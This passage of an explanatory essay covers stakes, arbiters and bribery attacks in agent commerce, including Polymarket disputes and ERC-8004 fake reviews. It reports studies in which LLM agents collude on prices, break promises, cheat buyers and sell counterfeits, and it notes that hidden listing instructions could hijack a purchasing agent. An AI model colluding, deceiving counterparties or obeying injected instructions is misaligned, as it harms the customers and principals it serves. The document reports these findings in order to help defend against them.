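Yang and colleagues designed a penalty called CARP, which lowers a merchant's rating when complaints are unusually common. Let *D* be the merchant's complaint rate, *r* its rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* the basic strength of the penalty. The rating falls by

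*w* × (1 + λ*r*) × (*D* − τ)

if *D* is above τ, and CARP imposes no penalty otherwise. The merchant's rating also recovers a little in each round, and merchants with low ratings sell less.

Merchants are penalized only for complaint rates above the threshold τ. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so even an honest merchant gets complaints. If enough merchants are nearly honest, the marketplace can estimate this background rate from those with the fewest complaints and set τ a little above it. In the experiments τ was about 7.5%. At that threshold, a merchant with a 7% complaint rate loses nothing, and one with a 17.5% rate pays for the extra ten percentage points.

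The term λ*r* raises the penalty for merchants with better ratings. Buyers are less suspicious of a trusted seller, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for an excess complaint is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect rating as for one with a rating of zero. The marketplace can't observe how much less suspicious buyers are, so Yang and colleagues had to assume a figure.

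CARP gave the best combination of protecting buyers and sparing honest sellers for all four models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a flat penalty, 96% under three standard reputation systems and 89% under CARP without the dead zone.

But losing sales barely changed how much the merchants lied, contrary to what the deterrence condition assumes. They became more honest only when the researchers added a note, after a merchant's score fell, suggesting that it reconsider whatever might have caused the fall. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, false attributes fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 to 34 points for the others. A marketplace can't make a dishonest operator install such a note, so CARP would mainly protect buyers from that operator's agent by steering them to other sellers.

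Merchants told to exploit the dead zone lied too much and lost their ratings, but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A merchant who calculated perfectly would stay just inside the zone and mislead about 2.3% of buyers. If only 30% of misled buyers complained, that figure would rise to 8.8%.

All of this works only if buyers eventually notice that they were misled. A buyer will find out when it rains whether a coat is "fully waterproof", but may never learn that "organic" rice wasn't organic. In the simulation, the researchers set the rate at which misled buyers complain, so some of them always notice. If misled buyers complained no more often than satisfied ones, a liar would be indistinguishable from an honest seller, and CARP would penalize neither. CARP also depends on merchants wanting to keep selling, but the mugger wants only one wallet and has no future sales to protect.

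### Claims with no observable consequence

Suppose the mugger promises happy lives to people in another world that nobody here will ever see. Every remedy so far relies on evidence that is more likely to appear if the claim is false, such as a failed test or a complaint, and here there is no such evidence. In a related result for markets, Vaccari proves that no procedure based only on the participants' reports can accept every truthful set of reports and reject every set that conflicts with the facts. A false report can be worded exactly like one that would have been true in different circumstances.

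An arbiter who sees the same things whether the mugger is honest or lying has to rule against him equally often in both cases. The arbiter could make *q* as high as 50% by tossing a coin, but *e* would then be 50% too. With any stake, honest claimants lose as much on average as frauds, so a stake large enough to deter frauds would also leave honest claimants with a loss. A larger stake, a longer wait or a more honest custodian would not change this.

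Pascal could still look for a signal that doesn't require anyone to judge whether the mugger kept his promise. Or he could ask the mugger to promise something visible as well, such as a gold coin by noon, and to post a bond that Pascal collects if the coin doesn't appear. But if the coin does appear, the mugger gets the bond back and can break his promise about the other world without losing anything.

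## Collusion between claimants, judges and agents

A stake protects the person who accepts the offer only if the arbiter follows the evidence and the claimant actually loses any forfeited money. A dishonest claimant can evade both conditions by colluding with the people who judge the claim or who hold or insure the stake, or by secretly filling those roles.

### What a false verdict is worth

Suppose an arbiter has found that an inventor's battery doesn't work, and the inventor is about to lose a $1,200 stake. The inventor would gain by paying anything less than $1,200 for the opposite ruling. The arbiter will refuse only if taking the bribe would cost more than that on average. Let *m* be the chance that someone exposes the bribe, and *A* what the arbiter would then lose, such as a bond or future fees. An arbiter who cares only about money stays honest if

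*mA* > *S*.

Bribery is unprofitable when the stake is smaller than what the arbiter expects to lose by taking a bribe. If exposure would cost the arbiter $5,000 in future fees but happens only 4% of the time, that expected loss is $200. A $125 stake is then too small to make a bribe worthwhile, while a $1,200 stake is large enough. In the earlier $100 example, where the arbiter catches 80% of false claims, the acceptor should therefore ask for a stake between $125 and $200.

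A fraud who has to pay a $200 bribe whenever the arbiter catches him still loses money on a $100 deal, because the bribes cost him $160 on average. But the money goes to the arbiter, and the acceptor gets no compensation. If the arbiter accepted $50 instead, a fraud with a $1,200 stake would pay an average of $40 in bribes and $36 in holding costs, leaving him a $24 profit on the same deal.

Escrow lowers the stake needed here to $25, but it doesn't make bribery less tempting. A bribed arbiter can release the $100 price as well as the stake, so a false verdict is still worth $125.

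The economist Jean Tirole studied a similar problem inside organisations in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker wants to hide, and the two can agree to suppress it and share the gain. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it. That makes supervision expensive, so the owner may prefer to reduce how much the worker would lose if the evidence were reported.

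An acceptor could copy Tirole's remedy by giving the forfeited stake to the arbiter, who would then gain nothing from a smaller bribe. But the supervisor in Tirole's model can hide evidence but can't invent it. An arbiter who can rule without proof would have a reason to condemn honest claimants for the reward, or to threaten to do so unless they pay.

### Stakes that return to the claimant

A claimant can also lose the case and get the money back. Suppose the terms give half of a forfeited stake to whoever proves the claim false. As soon as the fraud has the acceptor's payment, a friend of his files the challenge and returns the reward. If a share φ of the forfeited stake comes back through confederates, the real stake is only

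(1 − φ)*S*.

A $125 stake is then worth only $62.50, too little to deter him. The next table shows the stake the acceptor would have to demand in the $100 example, with an arbiter who catches 80% of false claims and a holding cost of three cents on the dollar.

| Share that returns to the fraud | Stake needed to deter the fraud |
|---|---|
| none | $120 |
| half | $233 |
| 90% | $909 |
| all | $3,333 |

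Honest claimants won't stake more than $1,200, so no stake works once a fraudulent claimant can recover more than about 93% of it. An acceptor who doesn't know where a forfeited stake would go should count only the part that goes to someone the claimant can't control, such as the acceptor or an independent charity.

### How a claimant can play the other parts

A claimant can most easily recover his whole stake by acting as the escrow agent himself. He may own the escrow site he recommends, in which case he also gets the price. The acceptor should choose the custodian and find its address independently. A program that holds the funds needs the same care, because someone may have the power to withdraw them or rewrite the program. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, audited the program that connects Polymarket, a large betting site, to the service that settles its disputes, and reports that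 the program's owner can do both. That power may be a sensible precaution against faults, but users have to trust the owner.

A claimant who owns an insurer can sell himself $1 million of cover for $10. He pays the premium to his own company, and if the company has only $1,000 in the bank, an acceptor could recover no more than that. A low premium is informative only if the insurer has enough money to pay claims and would suffer from losing it.

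A claimant can manipulate odds in a similar way. With two accounts, he can bet against himself at 19 to 1, so that a market appears to give his claim a 95% chance. This costs him only the fees if nobody else is trading. It is riskier in a busy market, because doubters can sell him contracts at that price, and he loses 95 cents on each one if his claim fails.

Even a busy market may reflect the opinions of only a few people. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that on Polymarket, 1% of wallets controlled 68% of the money bet on the American congressional elections. This isn't evidence of manipulation, since some people bet more than others. But an acceptor who relies on a market's odds should check how many independent bettors set them.

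The acceptor's own agent may be the weakest point. Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend $10,000, and a claimant offers the agent's operator $500 to accept a worthless service. If the operator agrees, the company loses $10,000. A large stake doesn't help if the same agent decides whether the work was acceptable and whether to file a challenge, so the company should give those decisions to somebody else.

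If the agent is software, the claimant may not need to pay a bribe. Hidden instructions in a product listing could cause the agent to approve the purchase. No threatened loss would deter an agent that hasn't detected anything wrong, so the bribery condition offers no protection here.

### Bribes that never have to be paid

Spreading the decision over many voters means that a claimant must bribe a majority of them, but *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to do this for free. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, credits the method to the computer scientist Andrew Miller.

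The attack works on votes that reward people for agreeing with the majority. Suppose each voter earns $10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. If everyone expects the others to tell the truth, each voter earns more by telling the truth. The attacker then promises $11 to anyone who gives the false answer, but only if the false answer loses.

| What most others answer | Truthful vote | False vote, no bribe offered | False vote, bribe offered |
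|---|---|---|---|
| the truth | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| the falsehood | $0 | $10 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, voters earn more by voting for the false answer whatever the others do, even if they are sure the attack will fail. If they all reason this way, the false answer wins and the attacker owes them nothing. In general, the bribe has to be *P* + ε, where *P* is the normal reward and ε is any small amount.

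Voters have to believe that the attacker would pay if the attack failed. He can convince them by locking the money in an escrow program, the same device an honest claimant would use. The attack fails only if at most 500 of the 1,001 voters give the false answer, so $5,500 would cover the promise.

*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) compares two other kinds of bribe, one paid to everyone who obeys and one paid only if the attack succeeds. Both cost the attacker money when he wins.

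The table assumes that voters care only about these payments. Many people would probably refuse to lie for an extra dollar, and Buterin suggests that altruism may help explain why systems with this weakness have survived. He also recommends making voters put down large deposits, with the minority losing more when the vote is close. If a voter in a narrow minority lost $990, the attacker would have to promise each voter more than $1,000 and put about $500,000 in escrow, though he would get it all back if the attack worked.

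People who would lose from a false answer can offer counter-bribes, a possibility explored in *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*. The same post notes that UMA, which settles Polymarket's disputes, uses a token that should lose value if people discover that the vote is corrupt, which would hurt voters who hold it.

That protection is weaker when ownership is widely spread. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows this for the people who maintain a blockchain, and the same reasoning applies to voters. Suppose a voting token is worth $100 million in total and would lose half its value after a corrupt verdict. A single owner would want at least $50 million to allow one. If 10,000 people owned equal shares, each would lose $5,000. But if each person thought their vote changed the chance of corruption by only one percentage point, they would vote falsely for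 a little over $50. The attacker could buy a majority for about $250,000.

### Two disputed bets on Polymarket

On Polymarket, token holders can decide who gets the money. Users trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. To settle a market, someone proposes an answer and backs it with a bond, usually $750. Anyone who disagrees can post an equal bond, which leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, holders of UMA's token vote, and those with more tokens staked have more votes (Polymarket documentation).

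The $750 bond is tiny compared with some of the bets. A trader who would win $100,000 from a false answer should be willing to risk the bond even if there is only a 1% chance that nobody objects.

In March 2025, traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the odds of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, and that the market resolved to "yes" although the two countries hadn't officially agreed to anything. ForkLog relayed an allegation that one large token holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, about 25% of the votes, to make a false answer win and profit from it.

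A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so others must have voted the same way, though not necessarily as part of a plot. UMA voters in the minority lose money, and several people told DL News that voters therefore choose the answer they expect to win. One voter admitted privately to voting against their own opinion. If enough people do this, a large holder who votes early and visibly can swing the result without paying anyone.

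The other big dispute of 2025 was over a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Its trading volume reached $242 million. At a NATO summit in June, he wore a dark jacket and matching trousers that many news outlets called a suit, but UMA's voters decided three times that he had not worn one. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, "no suit yet" got 92.74% and 93.76% of the vote in the first two disputes, and "no suit" got 93.25% in the last. The market resolved to "no" on July 8.

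Losing bettors said large UMA holders had ignored the news reports to take their money. One called it "the biggest scam in Polymarket history", according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The voters could reasonably reply that they were at least consistent, since in May they had ruled that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. A defender quoted by the journalist Tim Craig said voters had a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules to keep the system healthy in the long run.

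The lopsided votes don't settle the argument, because the percentages count tokens, not people. It is hard to tell from a 93% vote whether thousands of holders agreed independently or a few large ones did.

### Voters who bet on their own verdicts

The Defiant (2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026 found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result.

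Barron's (2026) found many more conflicts of interest. In its random sample of 50 markets settled by a UMA vote over four months, some voters had active bets in 36. All of those voters supported the side they had bet on.

Honest voters would produce this pattern too, because someone who believes the answer is "no" may well bet on "no" and then vote for it. But the figures do show that voters often have much more to gain from one verdict than from the other. This is the situation the bribery condition warns about, and a voter's own $50,000 bet can create it without a bribe from anyone.

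Polymarket told Barron's that voters must stake tokens and lose some of them for incorrect votes. But the system counts a vote as incorrect when it differs from the majority's, so the penalty discourages a lone cheat but not a group large enough to win the vote.

A voter who calls himself *Scout* has openly defended betting on disputes he was helping to decide, which he acknowledged doing regularly. He sat on a committee that votes on behalf of other token holders and accounts for about 8% of votes. The committee dismissed him after allegations of manipulation, which he denied. He said voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research (*Strange Judges* (2026)). He may be right, but paying voters for careful work would be a safer way to get it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on which side wins.

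### What changed by late 2026

After the minerals and suit disputes, UMA restricted who could propose answers on Polymarket. Since August 2025, only approved addresses can propose answers, and there were 37 at the start, according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). This should prevent some careless or dishonest proposals, but it didn't change who votes when people dispute an answer.

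Disputes kept growing, and 230 contracts went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier (Briefs). In June, $345 million depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). People could honestly disagree about that, but a lawsuit filed by July alleged that the process itself was open to manipulation (Vigna 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

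Polymarket has moved some decisions away from UMA's token vote, which it still uses for other markets. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?*, an automatic data service called Chainlink settles its markets on short-term price movements, and the company's own staff decide outcomes on its separate American exchange. The new connection to UMA that OpenZeppelin audited in July 2026 gives UMA's staff more control over bonds and challenge periods, but still relies on UMA's voters for contested answers. It also lets a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator enter a result if UMA's system gets stuck. Polymarket plans to issue its own token, which might replace UMA's in disputes (The Paypers). A new token would have the same problem if its biggest holders could also bet.

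### Cheap identities in ERC-8004

Votes and reviews are even easier to corrupt when one person can pose as many people. ERC-8004, a standard launched on Ethereum in January 2026, is meant to help AI agents decide which strangers to trust. It gives agents public identities and lets others post feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

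| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

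The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source. That doesn't prove that one person controlled the wallets, since a company might fund wallets for its customers. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which suggests that the reviews came from software rather than satisfied customers.

ERC-8004 stops an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the owner can review it from another wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent, and at least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no proof of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made any payment of the type that x402 normally uses.

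The scores are also easy to distort, because the standard's basic summary is a plain average and a review can contain almost any number. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Some reviewers used the score field to record an agent's revenue in dollars, so an average could mix a rating of 90 with sales of $1,600.

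The standard's designers warn against using the raw average and expect other services to filter out bad reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems needed for this filtering didn't exist yet. Until they do, these ratings can't take the place of a posted bond, because a seller who loses an excellent score can buy it back for a few cents.

There isn't much to steal yet, either. The typical agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents, though that was still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

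### When AI agents cooperate against their customers

Language models can collude without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents had no instructions to collude and couldn't message each other, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

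In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found that AI sellers were more likely to collude to keep prices up when they could communicate, though the effect varied between models. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated vending businesses, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

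These experiments are about sellers, who all gain when prices rise. A claimant and an evaluator have no such common interest unless someone gives them one. ERC-8183's sample code creates one by paying fees only on approval, and no bribe would appear in the records. Two agents that take turns judging each other's work could similarly come to approve each other's poor work, each hoping the other will do the same.

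### Defences that help

Choosing arbiters at random, after the claimant has posted the stake, makes it harder to bribe them in advance. Suppose a fraud controls 30% of a large pool of arbiters. He will control a single arbiter drawn from it 30% of the time, a majority of a panel of three about 22% of the time, and a majority of a panel of fifteen 5% of the time. But if he controls 60% of the pool, a larger panel helps him, and he will have a majority on a panel of fifteen 79% of the time.

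Drawing judges at random works only if the fraud can't fill the pool with his own accounts. It also doesn't stop him from making a *P* + ε offer to whoever is chosen. Secret ballots help against such offers if judges can't prove afterwards how they voted, because he then doesn't know whom to pay.

Appeals make a bribe less valuable to the claimant and riskier for the arbiter. If an independent panel would overturn a corrupt verdict 80% of the time, a false ruling on a $1,200 stake is worth only $240 on average to the claimant. An arbiter who would lose a $500 bond when overturned expects to lose $400, and so should refuse any bribe of $240 or less. This works only if someone files the appeal and the last panel is honest. Arbiters who sincerely disagreed with that panel also lose their bonds, so they may try to guess its opinion, as UMA's voters seem to do with each other.

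The arbiter's bond must stay locked until the appeal period ends. The Ethereum Foundation (2016) described a similar weakness in early designs for securing blockchains with deposits. An attacker could cheaply buy the old keys of people who had already got their deposits back, because those people no longer had anything to lose.

Separate ownership deals with conflicts of interest more directly. The custodian, arbiter and insurer shouldn't belong to the claimant or to one another, and arbiters shouldn't have bets on the cases they decide. The betting rule is hard to enforce when arbiters vote from anonymous wallets, since they can bet from a different one.

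Most of these defences therefore depend on knowing who is behind an account. For ERC-8004, Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal (the person or organisation in control) instead of per address. Reviewers could prove their identity, or the system could group wallets funded from the same source and cap each group's influence. The researchers also recommend tying each review to a real payment or task, and replacing the average with a median or similar measure so that one absurd number can't decide the score.

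Funding records won't expose a fraud who pays for each wallet separately. Verified identities are harder to multiply, but people can rent theirs out. If 501 verified people would each rent out an account for $20, a majority of 1,001 voters would cost about $10,000. That cost is high enough to protect a $125 stake, but too low to protect a $242 million market.

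## How an AI agent can demand stakes in a negotiation

Companies can let software agents bargain with other companies' agents and can program their own to demand stakes. The conditions for a workable stake assume that claimants respond to what they stand to gain or lose. Experiments suggest that language models often do, but not reliably enough for an agent to depend on deterrence alone.

### Whether language models keep promises

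*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six simple games. In one, three players start with five tokens each and choose how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by half and is split equally. The researchers told the model that it had publicly promised a certain contribution, told it what the others had promised, and asked what it would actually do. If everyone had promised all five tokens and only the model broke its promise, contributing nothing, it would gain 2.5 tokens and the other players would lose 2.5 each.

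On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate was 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, 56.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63.9% for GPT-5 and 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

This is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it sounds, because the researchers chose the promises, told the models to maximize their payouts and attached no penalty to breaking a promise. A model might be more reluctant to break a promise it had made itself. But an acceptor shouldn't count on that, and the results are what the theory of cheap talk predicts.

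Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal that it is about to break its word. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and most of it showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

### Buyers who look at the price

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied sellers who know more than their customers, as car mechanics do. GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and solving it was worth $10. A treatment that cost the seller $6 solved either problem, while one that cost $2 solved only the small problem. Buyers who stayed out of the market got $1.60.

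Most markets without a liability rule collapsed when the agents met only once, because buyers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part, but the sellers kept cheating. The table shows how often sellers cheated in the repeated game when buyers couldn't tell them apart. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment with nearly the same rules.

| Sellers | Used the cheap treatment on a big problem | Charged for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one |
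|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | nearly 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximize its own payoff | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximize the joint payoff | 6% | 7% |

A one-line instruction made the sellers almost completely honest. That is encouraging for companies that want honest agents, but it doesn't help an acceptor, who can't see the other agent's instructions or verify a claim that it was built for fairness.

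The buyers mostly looked at how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. In one version, sellers could charge only for the treatment they gave. Sellers with no stated goal asked an average of $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, so they earned $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the expensive one. Buyers should therefore have expected the cheap treatment, which at that price was worth only $1 to them on average. Every buyer bought, even though staying out was worth more.

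This habit is dangerous for an agent that receives extravagant offers, because a mugger can always make the price look small. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds didn't reliably help either. When sellers tried to maximize their own payoffs, the four buyers together earned $55 over 16 rounds if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out.

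A liability rule that required sellers to solve the buyer's problem worked better. Under it, every buyer took part, though many sellers still overcharged. The simulation enforced the rule perfectly, so a real arbiter would probably do worse.

### A market where sellers could post a stake

Lei and colleagues came closer to testing stakes between agents with TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where sellers could back their advertisements with stakes called truth warrants. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers, who traded for ten rounds. Sellers could make good or poor products and advertise either kind as good. The market fixed the prices, and buyers discovered the true quality after paying. If a seller had warranted a false claim, the buyer could spend $1 to challenge it and collect the seller's $8 stake.

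| What the seller does | Production cost | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |
| Does the same with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | $2 | $8 | −$2 | $3 |

The researchers ran each version of the market five times. With ratings alone, sellers sold an average of 45.8 counterfeits (poor products advertised as good) per run. With both ratings and warrants, they sold 14.0. The buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485, and the sellers' profits rose from $1,234 to $1,625.

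If buyers challenge a fraction *q* of warranted counterfeits, each one earns the seller 6 − 8*q* dollars on average. A good product earns $4, so cheating on a single item stops paying when

6 − 8*q* < 4, or *q* > 1/4.

But sellers could spend only $18 on production in each round, and two counterfeits cost as much to make as one good product. The two counterfeits together earn 12 − 16*q*, so a seller short of money should keep cheating until buyers challenge more than half of them. A seller with no good product to offer would still make money from counterfeits as long as buyers challenged fewer than three-quarters of them.

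The stakes may not explain all of the improvement. Buyers bought everything on offer, with or without a warrant, so a calculating seller would have sold counterfeits without warrants and risked nothing. The sellers were more honest than their incentives required. A stake protects an acceptor only if the acceptor turns down offers that lack one.

Lei and colleagues also posted messages to the sellers about financial trouble. In these runs the sellers could talk to one another, and they cheated much less even without warrants, so each result should be compared with others in the same row.

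| Message to the sellers | Counterfeits with ratings only | Counterfeits with ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Rivals have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

News of a price war removed most of the warrants' effect on cheating, although buyers still did slightly better with warrants than without them. Yet the market's prices were fixed, so the news did not change the payoff from honesty or cheating. The numbers are rough because there were only five runs and their results varied widely. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

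The sellers' answers to the researchers' questions are a reason to prefer posted stakes to ratings. In the market without warrants, every seller said it would switch to poor products in the final round. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would abandon an identity with many bad reviews and start again. The questions offered a choice between an honest and a dishonest plan, which may have encouraged some of these answers.

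Even a well-designed rule may not work on every model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in the same auction, where bidding truthfully was always the best strategy. One model behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, and the other barely did. A stake that would deter a calculating fraud might also have no effect on an agent that ignores the risk of losing it. An acceptor should therefore ask for a stake large enough to cover its own loss, even if a smaller one would deter a rational claimant.

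As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test in which AI agents receive extravagant, unverifiable offers and can demand stakes. It isn't known whether the agents would think to demand stakes, or whether a fraud could persuade them by posting a small bond.

### A procedure for answering an offer

An agent could handle an offer from a stranger in seven steps:

1. Separate promises from threats, and don't ask for a stake behind a threat.
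2. Add up the full price, including data, permissions and effort.
3. Propose payment on delivery.
4. If the claimant needs something in advance, agree on a claim that an arbiter can check and calculate the stake.
5. Check the deposit and the arbiter's independence at the source.
6. Limit the total amount at risk.
7. Ask the principal about anything outside the agent's mandate.

Suppose an unknown agent contacts a furniture maker's purchasing agent and says its AI model will bring the company $50 million of new orders within a year. In return, the unknown agent asks for a $200 fee, control of an advertising account containing $250, and the company's customer list.

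If the stranger had also threatened to post false reviews unless the company hired it, the purchasing agent shouldn't have asked for proof that it was serious, because posting a bond could give the stranger a reason to carry out the threat. This mistake would be especially harmful for agents with certain instructions. A test prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tells the agent to ignore threats that aren't credible and always give in to highly effective ones. An agent with those instructions could ignore a bluff, but might have to give in once the other side posted a bond.

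Besides paying the $200 fee, the company could lose the $250 in the advertising account, and an employee would spend $50 worth of time setting up access. The customer list is harder to value because the company can't take it back, and a stake wouldn't restore its customers' privacy. The agent should offer invented customer records instead, which makes the full price $500.

The agent next proposes paying the fee after the orders arrive. The stranger agrees, as long as an independent custodian holds the $200 until then, but says it can't find customers without advertising. So the company still has to risk $300 in advertising and staff time.

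Waiting a year to check the $50 million promise would tie up the stake for too long, so the two agents agree on a smaller claim, that within 30 days the advertisements will bring in $5,000 of orders that new customers pay for and don't return. The company makes a 20% profit on its sales, so this result would be worth $1,000, twice the full price. The purchasing agent should base its decision on that $1,000 and ignore the $50 million, which has no stake behind it.

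### Working out the stake

Suppose the arbiter catches 80% of false claims and wrongly judges 2% of true ones to be false, and tying up a dollar of stake costs three cents.

A fraud could use the $250 to advertise something of its own. It would also receive the $200 fee whenever the arbiter failed to catch it, which adds $40 on average. Its expected gain is therefore $290, so the stake must be more than $290/0.83, or about $349, to deter it.

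The company would lose $300 on a false claim, plus an average of $40 in fees that the custodian wrongly pays out. To cover this $340, the stake must be at least $340/0.8, or $425.

An honest claimant that spends $120 on the work would have an average of $76 left from the fee. If holding costs and wrongful forfeiture cost it five cents per dollar staked, it could afford to stake up to $1,520.

| | Fee paid in advance | Fee held in escrow |
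|---|---|---|
| Stake needed to deter a fraud | $542 | $349 |
| Stake needed to cover the company's loss | $625 | $425 |
| Most an honest claimant could afford | $1,600 | $1,520 |

The agent asks for a stake of $450. At that stake, an honest claimant would expect to make $53.50 and a fraud would expect to lose $83.50. If the stranger refuses, the agent should turn down the offer. An honest claimant who doesn't have $450 could run a trial a fifth of the size, with a $40 fee and $50 of advertising. A stake of $135 would then cover the company's loss.

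The sales target should be low enough that an honest claimant can almost always reach it. A claimant that kept its promises but missed the target one time in ten through bad luck would make less than $3 on average, and would probably decide the deal wasn't worth the trouble.

The company would receive the stake if it were forfeited, so it has a reason to hide some orders. The sales figures should therefore come from its payment processor. The stranger could try to fake success by ordering $5,000 of furniture itself and then returning it, so returned goods don't count.

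### Checking the deposit and the arbiter

The stranger's agent may send a link to an account that appears to hold $450. The purchasing agent should ignore the link, find the custodian's address independently and ask the custodian about the deposit. If a program on a blockchain holds the money, the purchasing agent should read the balance from the blockchain and check who can withdraw it, when and on what conditions.

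The agent should also make sure the deposit backs only this deal. If the same $450 backed offers to ten companies, a fraudster could cheat all of them, gain $2,900 on average and lose at most one deposit.

A false verdict could be worth $650 to the stranger, because it would keep its stake and receive the fee. The agent should choose an arbiter that has no ties to the stranger and would lose more than $650, on average, by taking a bribe. The agent also shouldn't let the stranger supply the arbiter's references.

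*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft procedure for disputes between agents, rejects the assumption that a valid cryptographic proof means a seller has satisfied the contract. A signed record might prove that advertisements ran without showing that they brought in any customers.

Sun and colleagues warn that an adversary can word its messages in a negotiation to exploit a language model's biases and get better terms. A company can reduce this risk by letting the model discuss the offer while an ordinary program calculates the stake, checks the balance and enforces the spending limit. The adversary then can't persuade the program to accept a $45 stake instead of $450.

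### Limiting exposure and asking the principal

The calculation could be badly wrong if the arbiter is less reliable than the agent thinks. If *q* were 40% instead of 80%, a fraud would expect to make about $176 from this deal, and the company would lose an average of $240 each time.

Suppose the company lets its agent put at most $1,000 at risk with unproven sellers at any time. The agent can then accept two offers like this one, and two frauds would together cost an average of $480 even if *q* were 40%. The company also needs an annual limit, because the same seller could repeat the fraud every month under another name.

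If the trial works and the stranger asks for $50,000 to produce the rest of the $50 million, the agent should start the procedure again. A $450 stake is very little evidence that the stranger can be trusted with $50,000.

The agent can accept the trial if its mandate covers the fee, the advertising and the staff time. It should ask the company before sharing the customer list, signing a long contract or taking any other unauthorized risk. The Legal Context Protocol, the standard for recording the terms of a deal, can help by halting higher-risk choices until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026).

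### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets people authorise an agent's spending with digitally signed "mandates". More than 60 firms supported its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current design, in which a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Each has a receipt, and both sides can use these records as evidence in a dispute. The payments company Eco explains that when nobody will be there to approve the purchase, the user can sign mandates in advance that limit which merchants the agent may use and what it may buy.

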